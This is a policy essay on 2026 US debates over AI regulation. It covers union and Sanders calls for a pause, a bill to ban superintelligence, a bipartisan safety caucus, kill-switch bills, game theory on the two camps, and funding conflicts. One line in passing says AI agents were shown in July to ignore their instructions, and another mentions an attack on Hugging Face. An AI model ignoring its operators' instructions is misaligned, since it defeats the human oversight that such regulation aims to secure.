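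Blocking the moratorium together was much easier than writing a law together would have been, because every group that opposed it could keep its own favourite state law and nobody had to decide which risk should take priority. The victory was also incomplete, because Trump's executive order that December opened another way to attack the same state laws.

### Calls for a pause

In spring 2026 the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers appeared with Senator Sanders at a press conference. Futurism reported that they renewed his call to pause AI development until there were safety nets for displaced workers. The union leaders' own remarks were milder, and a worker could agree with them without wanting development to stop. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO criticised a race without "guardrails or protections for people", and Shawn Fain, the car workers'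 president, wanted the working class to get its "fair share".

Shuler spoke again in September at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) says the aim was to get Congress to work faster. The usual roles were partly reversed. According to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control", while Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, worried about unemployment and the dignity of work.

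A week later, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The sponsors say the bill would stop AI "oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", in a statement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and rules, nobody could train or modify a model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the California and Illinois laws. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

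AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions of the bill went to committee, and neither has become law. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

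### After the November elections

On 19 November three members of the House launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its 26 other founding members include seven Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus plans to support bipartisan safety bills and bring in experts quickly after an incident, according to Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. Casar and Yassamin Ansari joined even though they want to ban at least the most powerful kind of AI.

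The caucus unites parties more than camps. Its stated concerns are catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security, and its list of aims does not mention wages, monopolies or surveillance at work. Members can pursue those issues elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as on data centres and frontier models. It cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

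Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models the developer doesn't offer to others, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both bills address the danger from AI systems by giving federal security agencies more power, which people who fear concentrated power may not welcome.

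Trump can veto any of these. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The new caucus has eight Republicans.

### A model of why the camps should unite

Tegmark had a theoretical reason for bringing these people together. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), he and Peter Park used game theory to study the quarrel between people who care most about AI's current harms and those who care most about its future ones. In their model, AI threatens some groups now and others later. The later victims can help the current ones resist, but only by giving something up today.

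A simplified version of the later victim's choice is to help if

d × q × L > c.

Suppose a programmer is deciding whether to support striking illustrators. L is what she will eventually lose, q is how much her help raises the chance of preventing that loss, d is how much she values the future compared with the present, and c is what she gives up by helping now. She helps if d × q × L is greater than c. For example, let L be 200, q 0.1 and c 10. If d is 0.9, helping is worth 18 to her and she would support the strike, but if d is 0.4, it is worth 8 and she would not.

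Park and Tegmark draw similar conclusions from their fuller model. Current victims need the next victims to realise that they will be harmed too, and the movement holds together better when its members care about the future and think it can win. The companies benefit if the groups stay divided.

The model assumes that everyone faces the same opponent and that stopping it now also protects its later victims. That is reasonable for an illustrator and a programmer whose jobs are at risk from the same companies, but less obviously so for the two camps here, because some of their remedies conflict. Someone may refuse to support breaking up OpenAI because she thinks it would speed up a dangerous race, not because she is short-sighted or because a company has tricked her into splitting from her allies. Park and Tegmark compare their predictions with historical examples, which is a weaker test than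 observing people choose whether to cooperate.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many people who fear the owners have argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

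This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But a reader can take on a second worry without giving up the first, while legislators have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. Critics have in mind results like the narrow definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois audit law. California, though, passed its law against firing by software a year after its frontier AI law, so a legislature can evidently deal with both.

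Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work apart. These fields correspond roughly to the two camps, since ethics researchers tend to study bias and other present harms while safety researchers tend to study loss of control. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from the two fields, drawn from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields.

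If researchers chose partners at random, half of collaborations would stay within a field if the two fields were the same size, and 68% would if one were four times the size of the other. The separation is therefore real, but less extreme than the 80% figure suggests. The heavy reliance on a few papers to link the fields is more worrying, because many of the links could disappear if a handful of people changed jobs. The study covers machine-learning and language-technology conferences, so it provides little evidence about the lawyers and union officials who build political alliances.

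### Who benefits from the warnings?

The argument about distraction often turns into one about motives. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter fed the hype about AI and ignored the harm that companies were already doing. Musk signed the letter and then founded his own AI company, as AFP notes. Brennan and colleagues similarly complain that predictions of AGI help attract investment, since a product that might take over the world also sounds like a profitable one.

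People who fear the systems can answer that the warnings have become bad for business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia profits when AI developers speed up, accuses people who worry about AI of having a "God complex", according to The National. The employees who endorsed the Sanders bill asked Congress to forbid what their employers are trying to build. After July, people no longer had to rely on companies' claims that AI agents could ignore their instructions.

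Each side is right about some of the people it has in mind. A chief executive can sincerely fear his own product and also gain from saying so. It is more useful to ask whether he supports rules that would hurt his company's business, such as a ban or strict outside inspection, than whether he means what he writes.

### Who pays the campaigners?

Critics of the safety camp also point to its funders' investments in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Dustin Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for a large share of AI safety research. In 2023 Politico reported that it was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. People who fear the owners saw this as rich investors steering policy towards distant risks and away from the conduct of companies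 they partly owned.

Investment in a company creates a conflict of interest, but it hasn't made these campaigners reliable allies of Anthropic. Tallinn's institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Amodei still calls even a complete pause undesirable. Safety campaigners could add that they needed money years before most foundations took the subject seriously, and that investors in AI were among the people who did.

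Unions have taken money from the companies too. Futurism notes that the American Federation of Teachers received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The money was for a centre that trains teachers to use AI, and the union defends taking it by arguing that teachers should help decide how schools use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, still helped to draft the Declaration and has demanded that people stay in charge of AI. So far, company money seems to predict little about what either side says in public. It could still affect which fights they avoid, which would be hard for an outsider to see.

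### Can anyone trust rules that a company supports?

When AI executives called for regulation in September, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared them with AT&T. AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and, he wrote, got a government-enforced monopoly for 70 years. The Declaration includes a principle against letting companies unduly influence the rules that govern them, so anyone who takes that principle seriously has reason to be wary of any bill that OpenAI endorses.

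Mark MacCarthy, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, told The National that the AT&T comparison isn't quite accurate. He favours compulsory safety tests and liability for companies, whoever else supports them, but doubts the value of agreements to slow down. He thinks carelessness in products and testing caused the recent incidents, and that limiting models' capabilities would not have prevented them.

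The two camps disagree about facts as much as motives. OpenAI was careless in July, but the same carelessness with a much weaker model would not have led to the attack on Hugging Face. If developers can become careful enough as models improve, MacCarthy's tests and lawsuits may suffice. If they can't, Congress would also have to limit the models, even though some of the companies asking for limits may profit from them.

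### Slow AI down or share it out?

The camps also want different things from AI if it works well. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgement, help them learn faster and create new tasks, but that developers have too little incentive to build it this way. They discuss nine kinds of policy to change what companies build, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. Acemoglu and Autor could also sign a declaration against superintelligence without contradicting themselves, because they want to avoid systems designed to replace people.

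The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a newer group of more than 50 organisations, also tries to combine the aims. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose organisation Project Liberty wants people to control their own data. One of the coalition's projects is to design AI systems that are both open and safe, and the coalition will have to decide what to do when a system can't be both.

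Sanders has proposed separate bills for public ownership and for a pause. If the pause reduced the value of the companies by 30%, the yearly payment from his public fund would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $700. He could answer that the fund exists to give people power over AI, including the right to stop it, but voters who had come to rely on the payment might disagree.

### Shared demands and open disputes

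People from both camps have jointly called in writing for working off-switches, independent oversight, legal liability for developers, data rights, a conditional ban on superintelligence and a ban on legal personhood for AI. They have also lobbied together for states' freedom to pass their own AI laws and, in California, for outside audits, whistleblower protection and public computing power. Nearly all of these measures place outside restrictions on companies, and none requires either camp to trust the companies.

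The two camps have disagreed over the 2023 pause letter, the antitrust exemption that would let developers slow down together, and, during the debate on SB 1047, open-weight models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns against the dominance of large technology companies, worried that the bill would discourage developers from publishing open-weight models. The bill's supporters in the safety camp replied that developers should take precautions first.
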